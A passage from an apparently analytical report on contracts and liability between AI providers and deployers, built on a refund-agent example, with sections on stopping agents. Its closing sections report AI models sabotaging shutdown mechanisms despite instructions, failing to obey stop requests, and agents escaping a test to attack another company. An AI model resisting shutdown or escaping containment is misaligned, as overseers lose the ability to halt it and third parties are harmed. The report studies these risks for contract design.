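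The provider could also cut costs by using less computing power for each answer, and under terms that supply the model "as is", the travel company would have little basis for a complaint. Hart and colleagues conclude that the more damage cost cutting can do, the stronger the case for keeping the work in-house. The travel company cannot train its own model, but it can run the refund check on its own systems, where neither supplier can remove it.

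Ambulances in Stockholm are unusually good evidence of this effect, because chance largely determined whether a patient got a public or a private one. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms*, found that the private ambulances cost less and did better on measures in their contracts, such as response time. But their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, which amounts to 420 more deaths a year. Knutsson and Tyrefors also found signs that the private firms had saved money on staff quality.

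An ambulance contract is only roughly comparable to an AI contract, and the theory allows for private suppliers to provide better quality as well as worse. Poor drafting could also explain the result. *Procure Better*, a follow-up project at the Swedish research institute IFN, examines whether stricter requirements in Stockholm's later ambulance contracts solved the problem. Still, a buyer that looked only at response times would have concluded that the private service was better.

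### Contracts that leave the details for later

Some economists doubt that unforeseen events must make contracts fail. Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that the parties don't need to describe future events if they can estimate how much they might gain or lose. They can agree now on who gets what, and fill in the physical details once they know them.

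A contract that Tirole sets out for a research firm and its client shows how this could work. Adapted to the hold-up example, it has three clauses:

- The provider offers the travel company a version of the model that the provider chooses.
- The travel company either accepts the version and pays 4, or rejects it and pays nothing.
- The two companies make no other deal about it.

The provider now spends 3 on the training because it knows the travel company will pay 4 for a version that saves it 5, so each company gains 1. Nobody has to describe the training or prove that it took place. A court would only need to check whether the travel company accepted the new version and paid.

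The last clause is the weak point. Once the provider has spent the money, the travel company can reject the offer and propose 2.5 instead. Both companies would rather make that deal than waste the improved version, and courts generally let parties change a contract if both agree. A provider that expects this renegotiation does not invest. Tirole shows that when the parties can renegotiate, the buyer can always get at least half of the value.

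In Maskin and Tirole's more general scheme, one party reports the facts and the other may challenge the report. A party whose report is challenged pays a fine, and a challenger who is wrong pays twice as much to someone outside the contract. To stop the parties from renegotiating to avoid the larger fine, Maskin and Tirole make its size random. The random fine deters false challenges if the challenger dislikes risk.

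The travel company probably does dislike risk, but the scheme also assumes that both sides can estimate the likelihood of their gains and losses. The travel company can use past refunds to do this for everyday mistakes, but it can hardly do so for a night that costs $4 million. The scheme also assumes that both sides later learn what happened. A customer that tests a new version for a week cannot tell whether it is safer against an attack that comes once in three years. And the version of the scheme that permits renegotiation places no limit on payments between the parties, while standard terms cap most of them at a year's fees.

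Maskin and Tirole are criticizing the theory, not recommending that companies use such schemes. The theory assumes that parties can predict their gains but cannot write a contract about them. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis. The dispute matters less to providers and deployers than to theorists, because providers and deployers would still have trouble proving what happened even if unforeseen events were not a problem.

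### Reputation and repeat business

A provider that wants a customer to renew may keep promises that no court would enforce. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) call such informal agreements relational contracts in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. The parties keep these agreements because they value future business, so they need to know whether a promise was kept but do not need to prove it in court.

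*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a review of research on incentives, gives a condition that the economist Levin derived for when such an agreement can last. The informal bonus for good work can be no larger than

δ/(1 − δ) × (*s* − *s̄*)

Here *s* is what the two parties expect to gain each year from dealing with each other, *s̄* is what they would gain each year if they stopped, and δ is today's value of a dollar received next year. A party that doubts the relationship will last has a low δ.

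Suppose the provider must spend 3 every year to save the travel company 5, and supplies the improved model before it is paid. The informal bonus must be at least 3 to cover the provider's cost. Cooperating produces a yearly gain of 2, compared with 0 without the agreement. The condition is then 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, so δ must be at least 0.6. If each company sees only an even chance of renewal, δ is at most 0.5 and the agreement fails.

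When providers compete and a travel company can switch easily, it has a better bargaining position but a weaker informal agreement with any one provider. If the travel company and its provider could make a combined 1.5 a year by dealing with others instead, their gain from staying together falls to 0.5 and δ has to be about 0.86.

One side also often cannot tell how much the other values the relationship, a difficulty Halac points to in *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships*. A customer paying $600,000 a year may matter a great deal to a small integrator but hardly at all to a large provider. The travel company cannot tell which of its suppliers would care about losing its business.

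A large provider's strongest private incentive to work on safety may be its reputation with all its customers. This incentive works only if customers learn about failures and can tell who was at fault. PocketOS, for example, mainly blamed the systems around the model for its data loss, so other customers learned little about how carefully Anthropic had trained Claude. Failures are also rare enough that a provider could cut its safety work for years before anyone noticed.

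A written contract can support an informal one. *Formal Contracts, Relational Contracts, and the Holdup Problem* studies a seller that repeatedly invests for a buyer's benefit. A simple fixed price would achieve nothing in a single sale, but in some cases it allows more investment when the parties combine it with an informal agreement. In other cases, the parties do better with no written contract at all. Baker and colleagues show that control of the assets also matters, because it changes how tempting it is to break a promise. A provider that can alter a hosted model overnight can act on that temptation much more easily than one that has handed over a copy.

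### Choosing what to make provable

The theories so far treat the set of facts a court can verify as fixed. In *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), the buyer decides what evidence the supplier's actions will leave, and then offers payments for promised actions. The supplier breaks the contract only if the evidence rules out that it kept its promise. For example, if an integrator promises that a person will approve every refund above $500, a record of a $900 refund with no approval proves a breach.

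Corrao and colleagues separate the cost of drafting terms from the cost of proving a breach. Any drafting cost, however small, makes it best to have a limited number of categories. Suppose a contract already sorts the supplier's possible actions into narrow bands, and the buyer considers splitting one of them. Halving the band's width cuts the benefit of a split to about an eighth, but cuts the drafting cost only to about a quarter. Once the bands are narrow enough, another split is not worth making. Proof costs alone do not have this effect, because the buyer pays them only for actions that occur.

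The upper limit on the number of categories does not depend on the amount of money at stake, which may help explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "reasonable care". For the refund agent, the result supports using a few clear bands rather than a sliding scale of care. The agent could pay refunds below $100 by itself, those up to $500 after a second automated check, and larger ones only with a person's approval.

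In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, Rinehart (2025) suggests that AI could make contracts more complete by making them cheaper to draft. The model only partly supports this, because cheaper drafting allows more categories but any remaining cost still limits their number. Rinehart also doubts that data logs, model weights or a system's own explanations would meet legal standards of proof. That seems too pessimistic about payment records, which companies routinely use in commercial disputes, but fair about model weights, since an arbitrator could learn almost nothing from them about why an agent paid a particular refund.

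The model fits a negotiated contract with an integrator better than a provider's standard terms. It assumes that the buyer designs the contract, that the evidence reaches the buyer, and that the penalty for a proven breach is larger than anything the supplier could gain from the breach. Under standard terms, the provider writes the contract, keeps the records of how its model ran, and caps what it owes. Corrao and colleagues also argue that Maskin and Tirole's approach would not be enough by itself, because a party cannot usually prove a breach just by showing that it lost money. The travel company's missing $4 million would therefore not prove that the provider had done anything wrong.

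### A test for a contractual duty

These theories suggest four questions to ask about any safety duty that a provider or deployer might take on:

- **Can the parties define it?** They must be able to say in advance what counts as keeping the promise, in words that an arbitrator could apply.
- **Can the other party observe a breach?** If it cannot, it will never complain, and reputation will not help either.
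- **Can it prove the breach?** The evidence has to exist, and the party that needs it has to be able to get it.
- **Can the parties price it?** The fee has to cover the cost of the duty, and the penalty has to make breaking the promise more expensive than keeping it.

Three promises that the travel company might ask for do very differently on these questions.

| Promise | Define | Observe | Prove | Price |
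|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to make the model safe | Only loosely | Rarely, before an accident | With difficulty, from the provider's internal records | Hard, because nobody knows what extra care is worth |
| Give 30 days' notice before changing the model | Yes, if the contract says what counts as a change | Partly, by repeating the same tests each week | Yes, if the provider must keep and disclose release records | Yes, with a fixed sum for each breach |
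| Send no more than one refund in 1,000 to someone not entitled to it | Yes | Yes, by checking a sample of refunds | Yes, from the company's own payment records | Yes, if the cap is high enough |

How the parties can deal with a "no" depends on which column it is in. If they cannot define a duty, they can still agree on who will decide when the issue arises. If they can observe a breach but not prove it, the prospect of renewal may be enough to prevent it. If they can prove it but the liability cap makes the penalty too small, they can negotiate a higher cap for that promise. A breach that the other party cannot observe is the hardest to deal with, because that party cannot sue or take its business elsewhere over something it has not noticed.

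A promise can pass the test and still be insufficient. The refund target in the last row measures wrong payments but not exposed booking records, so an integrator could meet it by moving engineers from data security to refunds. Regulators face the same problem, since Hart and colleagues note that any regulatory policy can be seen as an incomplete contract.

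## Sharing the loss when both sides can prevent it

A provider and a deployer can each make an agent's failure less likely. If a travel company uses an agent to handle refunds, the provider can train the model to read fare rules correctly, and the company can limit what the agent pays out and have staff watch it. If the contract puts the whole loss on one of them, the other has little reason to take care. Dividing the loss can still leave both with too little reason to take care.

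### Why no split works

On a scale where the refund agent's $6 million loss is 100, a year's fees of $600,000 are 10. Suppose the chance of the loss is 10% in any year. Better training would cost the provider 3 and cut that chance by 5 percentage points. Limits and supervision would cost the travel company 2 and cut it by 4 points.

If neither company takes care, the expected loss is 10. If only one does, the cost of its precaution plus the remaining expected loss is 8. If both do, the chance of a loss falls to 1% and the total cost is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, so both precautions are worth taking.

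If the contract makes the provider bear a share *s* of any loss, training saves the provider 5*s*. It trains only if 5*s* is at least 3, so its share must be at least 60%. Supervision saves the travel company 4(1 − *s*). It supervises only if that is at least 2, so the provider's share can be at most 50%. No value of *s* makes both companies act. At 55% neither acts and the total cost returns to 10, so splitting the loss can be worse than making either company bear all of it.

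Splitting the loss can work, in the sense that both companies take precautions, if those precautions cost little enough. Each company's share of the loss must be at least the cost of its precaution divided by the loss the precaution prevents. Here the minimum shares are 3/5 for the provider and 2/4 for the deployer, which add up to 110%, so no split works. If training cost 2 instead of 3, the minimum shares would add up to 90%, and any contract that gave the provider between 40% and 50% of the loss would work.

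### Bargaining and the cheapest preventer

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argues that the problem of harm between businesses is "of a reciprocal nature". In the standard example, a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, but protecting them harms the factory, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. Coase recounts that economists had instead asked who caused the harm, and many had concluded that the law should make the factory's owner liable. If the two sides can bargain freely and neither is short of money, they will agree on the cheapest arrangement whoever the law makes liable. Economists call this the Coase theorem.

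If the travel company in the example bore the whole loss, it would supervise its agent and pay the provider up to 5 for training that costs 3. If the provider bore the whole loss, it would train the model and pay the travel company up to 4 for supervision that costs 2. Either way, both companies take care and the total cost is 6, so the liability rule only changes who pays whom.

*The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020) argues that Coase never meant to offer a theorem and used negotiated solutions as "a convenient fiction" to expose the errors of the older approach. A negotiated solution fails here because the travel company cannot prove that the provider did the training the company paid for. A deal in which the provider pays the travel company to limit refunds is easier to enforce, because the contract can let the provider inspect the agent's settings and see whether the company has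 set a nightly limit.

A simpler rule is the principle Gabison and Xian rely on, that whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply should pay for it. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) discuss this rule for accidents that both sides can prevent. Removing one percentage point of risk costs the travel company 0.5 and the provider 0.6, so the rule puts the loss on the travel company. The travel company then supervises, the provider does not train, and the total cost is 8.

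That is a good result only when the second precaution adds little. If the two precautions together cut the risk by 7 points instead of 9, taking both would also cost 8. For example, once a low nightly limit on refunds is in place, better training on fare rules can save only small sums. But the limit does not protect travellers' booking records, so the provider's care is still worth having there.

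### Holmstrom's problem of teams

The failure of every split is an instance of a more general result in Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). When people produce something together, each bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it adds, so each is tempted to rely on the others. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* states the conditions formally. Nobody can observe individual effort, so pay can depend only on total output, and the members' shares must add up to exactly that output.

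Agent failures often meet those conditions. An arbitrator can see that $4 million is missing but not how carefully each company worked, and the other company must bear any part of the loss that one company doesn't. Most precautions also come in degrees, such as more testing or more supervisors, which makes the problem worse than in the example. A provider that bears half the loss stops testing when another dollar of tests would save $2 in expected losses, because it would keep only $1 of that saving. The travel company stops adding precautions too early for the same reason.

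Adding an integrator makes it harder still. Suppose the integrator could run a check that costs 0.25 and cuts the risk by half a point. It would run the check only if it bore at least half the loss. The three parties' minimum shares would then add up to 160% of the loss.

Holmstrom's solution is to stop requiring the members' shares to add up to the team's total, so that together they can lose more than the team does. Someone outside the team has to receive the difference. Holmstrom suggests that this gives firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers an advantage over partnerships, where the members divide everything among themselves.

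*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that this solution can fail when the members dislike risk. It also describes a "massacre" contract, which keeps all the money inside the team and punishes all but one member after a bad result. Under such a contract, a provider and a deployer could draw lots after a failure, and the loser would bear the entire loss and also pay the other a large sum. Two cautious companies might take great care to avoid the draw, but their lawyers would be very unlikely to agree to it.

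### A standard of care or an extra fine

The parties can avoid this problem if one company's care can be proved. Suppose the contract requires the provider to run an agreed set of tests and fix any failures before each release. The provider pays for the whole loss if it doesn't do this and nothing if it does.

If the travel company supervises, a provider that skips the work saves 3 but has a 6% chance of paying 100, an expected cost of 6, so it does the work. The travel company then expects to bear any loss itself. Supervision costs it 2 and cuts its expected loss from 5 to 1, so it supervises. Each company faces almost the full consequences of its own carelessness, which no split of the loss could achieve.

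The rule could also be reversed, so that the travel company bears the loss only if it failed to set agreed limits, and the provider pays otherwise. The travel company would then spend 2 to avoid an expected loss of 5, and the provider would spend 3 to cut its expected loss from 6 to 1. The parties should therefore set the standard for whichever company's care is easier to prove, and have the other company bear the loss when that standard is met. Logs of the agent's actions could provide much of that proof.

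A liability cap can undermine this arrangement by making it profitable for the provider to skip the training. With the usual cap of one year's fees, the provider would save 3 and face a 6% chance of paying 10, an expected cost of only 0.6. The cap would have to be at least 50, or five years' fees, for the training to be worth its cost to the provider. Even with no cap, the provider would skip the training if the travel company had less than a 50% chance of proving that it was skipped.

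The other solution is to add a fine to the damages, which requires proof of the loss but not of how careful either side was. After a loss of 100, the provider could pay the travel company 45 in damages and pay a fine of 20 to someone outside the contract. The provider would then bear 65 and the travel company 55, both above their minimum shares. Training would save the provider 3.25, and supervision would save the travel company 2.2. Because the chance of a loss would fall to 1%, the expected fine would be only 0.2.

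| Arrangement | Does the provider train? | Does the deployer supervise? | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer bears the whole loss | No | Yes | 8 |
| Provider bears the whole loss | Yes | No | 8 |
| Provider bears 55%, deployer 45% | No | No | 10 |
| Provider pays only if it misses a provable standard | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Provider bears 65, deployer bears 55, with a fine of 20 | Yes | Yes | 6, plus an expected fine of 0.2 |

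The fine costs little on average but is hard to collect under a private contract. As with Maskin and Tirole's fines, both companies would do better to settle quietly and share the 20. English and American courts also refuse to enforce some contractual penalties. A fine imposed by the state avoids both problems, though the companies would still gain by hiding the failure. Whoever receives the fine profits when the agent fails, so it should not go to anyone who could send the agent a malicious message.

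*Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) suggests another solution, which is to pay informal bonuses under a relational contract. The paper's example is a cycling team, where each rider knows their own fitness that day much better than the managers do. A provider likewise knows more than its customers about the weaknesses of a new model version, which makes it harder to decide who has earned a bonus.

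### When the deployer should pay for hallucinations

The example takes each company's costs as given. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies how the best liability rule changes as the technology improves. It compares making the developer (here, the provider) pay for harm to third parties with making the operator (the deployer) pay.

In one model, an operator such as a doctor chooses between a safe option and a risky one, which pays more but injures someone if circumstances turn out to be bad. An AI system recommends one of the two. Its advice is either reliable and therefore right, or a hallucination that is right half the time by luck. The operator can pay to check the advice, which catches some of the hallucinations. The developer can pay to make the system more reliable, but the operator cannot see how much the developer spent.

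If the operator is liable, it checks the advice exactly when checking is worthwhile, and takes the risky option only when it should. But the developer then invests nothing, because it bears none of the harm and cannot charge more for improvements that buyers cannot see.

When the developer is liable, it invests until the cost of a little more reliability equals *qH*/2, where *q* is the chance that circumstances are bad and *H* is the harm. If the operator checks the advice and catches a share *m* of the hallucinations, the developer's incentive shrinks to (1 − *m*)*qH*/2, so better supervision can lead to a less reliable system. De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their results with a harm of 20, a 30% chance of bad circumstances and checks that catch 80% of hallucinations. With those values, checking would reduce the incentive from 3 to 0.6.

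De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can be the better rule only where it leads to supervision that is worth its cost. Once the technology is reliable enough, developer liability is always better, because it is the only rule that leads to further investment. With the values in their illustration, nobody uses the system if its starting reliability is below about 14%. Operator liability is better from there up to about 65%, and developer liability is better above that. A reliability of 65% means the advice is right about 83% of the time.

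This result assumes that the size of the harm stays fixed, but deployers tend to give better models larger tasks. It therefore does not establish that providers should soon bear the losses of every agent. In the same illustration, a liable operator stops checking once reliability reaches about 89%. If the harm were ten times as large, it would keep checking until reliability passed 99%. A model reliable enough to approve $50 refunds alone may still need supervision when the travel company lets it approve $5,000 ones.

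De Chiara and colleagues also examine a rule under which the operator pays unless it checked the advice, in which case the developer pays. This resembles the contract in which the travel company pays only if it failed to set the agreed limits. Plain operator liability would be better in few situations, but the rule leads to too much checking. If nobody can prove what the check found, an operator that cares little about its reputation may check the advice, discover a hallucination and go ahead anyway, because checking has already shifted liability to the developer. A travel company could do the same by having staff click "approve" on every refund. The contract would have to require the check and also specify what happens to a refund that fails it.

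Most of the conflict between the two rules disappears if operators can see how reliable the system is. They would then pay more for a more reliable one, and operator liability would lead both sides to take the right amount of care.

### Why a provider may still invest too little

Some problems remain even when firms can see a model's quality, if one provider serves many of them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyzes a single provider that sells a model to several competing firms, using travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots as the example. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm separately. The firms, which alone pay for accidents, can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

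The provider's training helps every firm, but it receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose each firm pays a subscription and also does some training itself. The amount of training the provider does, as a fraction of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, is then

φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

Here φ is the share of each deal's gain that the provider gets through bargaining, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well its training carries over to the firms' own tasks. If φ and ρ are both one half, the provider does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. It does even less if it charges by the amount of text the model processes, because these fees raise the cost of each sale and reduce the firms' output.

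All the firms would gain if they jointly paid the provider for more training. But each negotiates alone, and a travel agency that paid for better training would also improve its competitors' chatbots. This adds a second obstacle to the hold-up problem from the previous section, because even a customer willing to pay in full has reason to wait for another to do so.

The firms, by contrast, generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. When the provider does more training, each firm does correspondingly less, so total safety rises only once the provider has done more than the firms would have chosen on their own.

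In an extension of the model, Tsoy makes the provider pay part of the existing accident costs. The provider raises its fees to cover them, and nobody's investment changes. This is close to Coase's result, and it contradicts De Chiara and colleagues, who find that the choice of who pays is decisive. The results differ mainly for two reasons. Tsoy's firms know how much safety training the provider has done when they negotiate, whereas the operators that De Chiara and colleagues study have to guess. In this extension, Tsoy's firms also bargain with the provider over their own safety spending.

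A real travel company is in both positions. It can test each new version on a thousand old refund requests and negotiate a price that reflects the errors it finds. But it learns little about rare attacks from these tests, so the division of liability matters most for failures that customers cannot measure before they buy.

Tsoy's model is least reliable for those failures. It covers smaller errors that become steadily less frequent with more training data, and it excludes catastrophic risks. It also assumes that accidents increase in proportion to how much the firms use the AI model. That assumption fits misreadings of fare rules that occur at a steady rate much better than one update that makes hundreds of customers' agents fail on the same night. Tsoy also assumes that the competing firms are alike and that the AI model does not let any of them drive the others out of business.

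### Deployers that cannot pay

A liable company takes full care only if it can pay for the harm. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, consider dangerous products whose users injure other people, such as a lawnmower that throws a stone into a neighbour's eye. In their model, manufacturers compete and buyers can see how safe each product is. They find that the law should hold only users liable if users can pay for all the harm they cause. Users will then be careful, pay extra for safe products and buy the right number of them.

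If users cannot pay the full loss, Hay and Spier would make them liable up to the limit of their assets and the manufacturer liable for the rest. Suppose the loss of 100 falls entirely on outsiders and the travel company has assets of only 30. If it alone is liable, supervision costs it 2 but saves it only 1.2, so it does not supervise. Better training would save it only 1.5, so it will not pay the provider 3 for that either. The expected loss stays at 10, and outsiders bear 7 of it.

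If the provider has to cover the missing 70, training the model saves it 3.5, so it does the training. The travel company still does not supervise. The total cost falls to 8, and the victims receive full compensation.

This rule can backfire when the provider cannot tell risky customers from safe ones. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make. Of its buyers, 99% are harmless and value it at $12.99. The other 1% each cause $300 of harm, cannot pay for it, and value the product at $310.01. If the manufacturer is liable, it has to charge at least $13 to cover the average harm, so the harmless buyers stop buying. The price then rises to $310, which the harmful buyers are still willing to pay. Society loses $2.99 for every harmless buyer who leaves, and no harm is prevented.

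An AI provider can avoid some of this by charging different customers different prices. It can ask whether an agent will make payments and see how much each customer uses the model, but judging a customer's finances is harder. Hay and Spier show that when buyers know their own wealth and sellers do not, a seller may attract solvent buyers by offering a product with more safety features than are worth building. Solvent buyers choose it because they would have to pay for any harm, while buyers with no assets prefer a cheaper version.

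Hay and Spier leave open how far up a chain of suppliers liability should go. They ask whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rented truck that the bomber combined in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing should all have been responsible. The PocketOS data loss raises a similar question about Anthropic, Cursor and Railway, although in that case the user meant no harm.

### Agents and negotiated contracts

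The operator in De Chiara and colleagues' model reads a recommendation and then decides what to do. A refund agent sends the money itself, so the travel company's care consists mostly of choices it makes in advance, such as payment limits, access permissions and a way to halt the agent. These choices are easier to prove than attention, because a limit of $500 per refund appears in the agent's settings, while nobody can show that an employee really thought about each of 300 approvals. The parties can therefore write a standard of care for the deployer more easily for an agent than for a tool that only gives advice.

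None of the three models includes an attacker who reacts to precautions. In the example, training and supervision each remove a fixed number of percentage points, but an attacker who cannot trick a well-trained model may look for a customer that gave its agent too much access. One company's care can then achieve very little unless the other is careful too. The models of De Chiara and colleagues and of Tsoy also assume that the provider invests only once, before the sale, so neither covers an update that invalidates the deployer's tests months later.

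De Chiara and colleagues compare liability rules set by law. They deliberately leave out contracts in which payments depend on the harm or on whether the operator supervised, such as those with warranties, indemnities and caps. They doubt that such terms would work well, because supervision is hard to prove and some laws, such as the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, forbid companies to limit their product liability by contract. However, the directive covers compensation for individuals, so it would not stop a provider and a travel company from agreeing how to divide the $4 million in mistaken refunds between themselves.

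The travel company and its provider could agree to a contract that sets a standard for each of them. The provider would pay if it released an update without the agreed tests, unless the travel company had also removed the nightly limit. The travel company would bear the loss whenever it had removed that limit. Both would then take care, leaving a 1% chance of a loss that is nobody's fault under the contract. Who bears that risk would not change how either company behaves, so they could assign it to whichever can better survive a $6 million loss and adjust the fee to match.

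## A duty to stop the agent

A nightly limit on refunds reduces what an agent can pay out by mistake, but someone still has to stop the agent. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms do not require the provider to do so. Whether a contract could require it depends on what the parties mean by "stop".

### Three ways to stop an agent

The provider can cut off access to the model by refusing requests from the deployer's account. The deployer can halt its agent by shutting down the software that runs it or by removing the agent's access to payments and records. Someone can also tell the model to stop and rely on it to do so.

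A model's output does nothing until other software acts on it. Perez points out in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that closing a connection or cancelling a password stops that software whatever the model writes. Cutting off the model or halting the agent can therefore work even if the model resists.

| Kind of stop | Who can do it | How to measure it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off the model | The provider, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Time from the order to the first refused request | The agent's software may switch to another model |
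| Halting the agent | The deployer, or an integrator that runs the agent | Time from the order to the agent's last action in any connected system | Scheduled tasks and other agents may keep running |
| Telling the model to stop | Anyone whose messages reach the model | Share of test requests after which the model stops | The model may carry on, or obey an impostor |

A provider may not know that an agent needs to be stopped. In July 2026, according to Perez, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four more days to trace it to its own agents. A provider is likely to know even less about the travel company's refund agent, while the travel company can see the money leaving its account. It is therefore more realistic to expect a provider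 to act on the travel company's order than to notice the problem itself.

### What current terms say about suspension

Both companies' terms say that the provider "may" suspend a customer's access, but not that it must.

Anthropic may suspend access if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or under attack, that the customer or a user is breaking the law or Anthropic's rules, or that supplying the service has become illegal or materially more expensive. It may also suspend access if one of its vendors cuts it off. Wrong refunds do not clearly fit any of these grounds, because they cost the travel company money but do not put Anthropic's services at risk. The leaked booking records are a better ground, since the leak may break privacy law.

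OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lets it suspend a customer's access when the law requires it, when the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or when suspension is needed to prevent or end a "Security Emergency". That term covers any use that could reasonably result in a credible risk of harm, so it probably includes the leak and arguably the refunds. ConductAtlas's summary of the January 2026 agreement also lists three grounds.

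OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer before suspending access, though it can skip the warning where reasonably necessary. It must also try to keep an emergency suspension narrow. Anthropic promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but its terms do not clearly require that notice before it suspends access.

The contracts differ most on liability. Anthropic excludes all liability for losses that a suspension causes. OpenAI's suspension clause has no such exclusion, so a customer could claim for a wrongful suspension, but the agreement elsewhere excludes lost profits and caps liability at twelve months' fees.

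The US government negotiated limits on the provider's right to suspend service, but no duty for the provider to stop a failing agent. In the federal agency version of OpenAI's agreement, the main suspension clause no longer lists breach of the agreement as a ground, and a suspension may last only as long as reasonably necessary. These changes protect an agency from losing the service, but not from harm if a failing agent keeps running.

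Some private buyers ask for more. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a law firm's guide from October 2025, describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. It also describes terms that require vendors to pause a model that produces harmful results, even if the service is technically available. The guide doesn't report how many vendors accept such terms.

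### A sample stop clause

A useful clause has to cover the work an agent has set in motion as well as the agent itself. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, notes that an agent may already have handed work to another agent, scheduled a later action or started a program that runs without it. Stopping the agent fully requires cancelling that work, disabling the schedules, revoking access and then checking that nothing remains. If the records of what the agent started are incomplete, stopping it may also interrupt unrelated work.

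The travel company and its provider could agree to these terms:

1. Either company may order a stop by sending the other a digitally signed message. The other company must comply even if it disagrees.
2. Within five minutes of the order, the provider will refuse all requests from the refund agent's account, and the travel company will block the agent's access to payments and booking records.
3. The stop covers running and scheduled tasks, any other agents that the refund agent has started, and every stored password or access key they use.
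4. No new refund may start after the stop. The travel company will complete or reverse each refund in progress within one hour. The agent may restart only with the travel company's written approval.
5. The companies will test the stop together every three months on a copy of the agent that cannot move real money.
6. If the provider misses the five-minute limit, it will pay $4,000 for each extra minute in which refunds still go out, up to $2 million. The general liability cap does not apply to this sum.

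The clause does fairly well on the four-part test. The parties can define the time limit, the accounts and the end state, although "safe" means something different for each kind of agent, and one that edits databases would need different instructions from one that pays refunds. The travel company can observe whether refunds have stopped, and can send a trial request to see whether the provider refuses it. It cannot see tasks the agent started on the provider's servers, so it relies on the provider's confirmation for those. Timestamps on the order and later requests can prove a delay if both companies keep their logs.

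The price depends on how fast the company loses money. If the $4 million went out steadily over eight hours, the company lost about $8,300 a minute. A payment of $4,000 a minute covers roughly half of that and leaves the company with a reason to keep its own block working. The provider would reach the usual $600,000 cap after two and a half hours and owe nothing more, so the clause needs its own limit. The provider could spread the cost over many customers, because a hospital or a bank would want the same switch.

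Someone still has to give the order to stop in the middle of the night. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that deployers set the thresholds for intervening. The travel company's payment system could order a stop automatically once refunds passed $20,000 in 15 minutes. At the rate in the example, the agent would reach that threshold in under three minutes and pay out about $62,000 in total before the five-minute limit expired, instead of $4 million.

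A clause requiring the provider to stop any agent "behaving dangerously" would do much worse on the test, because the parties could not define that phrase precisely and the travel company could rarely prove what the provider had noticed.

### Hard cases for the clause

If the agent stops partway through a refund, after sending the money but before marking the booking as refunded, it may pay the same customer again when it restarts. Perez compares this with a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent. The travel company can give each refund a unique reference number so that its bank rejects duplicates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing its effects. Here that is the travel company, so the sample clause makes it responsible for completing or reversing refunds.

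The agent may also have promised a customer a refund just before it was stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a legal kill switch, a contract term under which withdrawing an agent's authority also cancels every credential derived from it, including those of other agents it has started. The document withdrawing authority would also settle the legal status of what the agent did before and after the withdrawal. That could work between companies that signed the contract, but a customer who did not know about the stop might still be able to enforce the refund promise.

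**A model on another company's cloud.** Suppose the travel company rents the model through a cloud company instead of directly from the provider. The cloud company then controls the account, and the provider may be unable to tell which requests come from the refund agent. The travel company therefore needs the cloud company to promise to stop the agent. It still needs its own block on payments, in case the agent's software switches to a different model when the first one stops responding.

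If the travel company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, the provider has no access to cut off. The duty to stop the agent falls entirely on the travel company, or on an integrator that runs the agent for it. Neither can stop a copy of the agent that someone has put on a computer outside their control.

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from the model. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone. The model returned worldwide on 1 July. A travel company whose refund agent depended on Fable 5 would have lost access to the model for almost three weeks, and Anthropic's terms would have barred any claim for the losses.

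A good argument for that exclusion is that a provider that had to pay for every mistaken suspension would wait for proof before acting, and outsiders could be harmed in the meantime. But Anthropic's terms do not make it pay for failing to act either, so it has no financial reason under those terms to get the decision right. The sample clause could improve on this by making the company that orders a stop bear the resulting losses and protecting the company that obeys. The travel company should also have staff ready to process urgent refunds by hand.

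### Whether models obey

Some early experiments found severe resistance to shutdown. In one that Perez cites, first published in 2025, Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish their task in up to 97% of runs, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Most models were more likely to resist when that instruction was part of the developer's standing instructions. But such tests are artificial, and Perez notes that models often treat the situation as a possible test and that nobody knows how common resistance is in real use. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations, the rate of resistance was about 16%.

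More recent models did better when they could check who was giving the order. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to respond, with a tool available to verify the request's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on software repairs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers.

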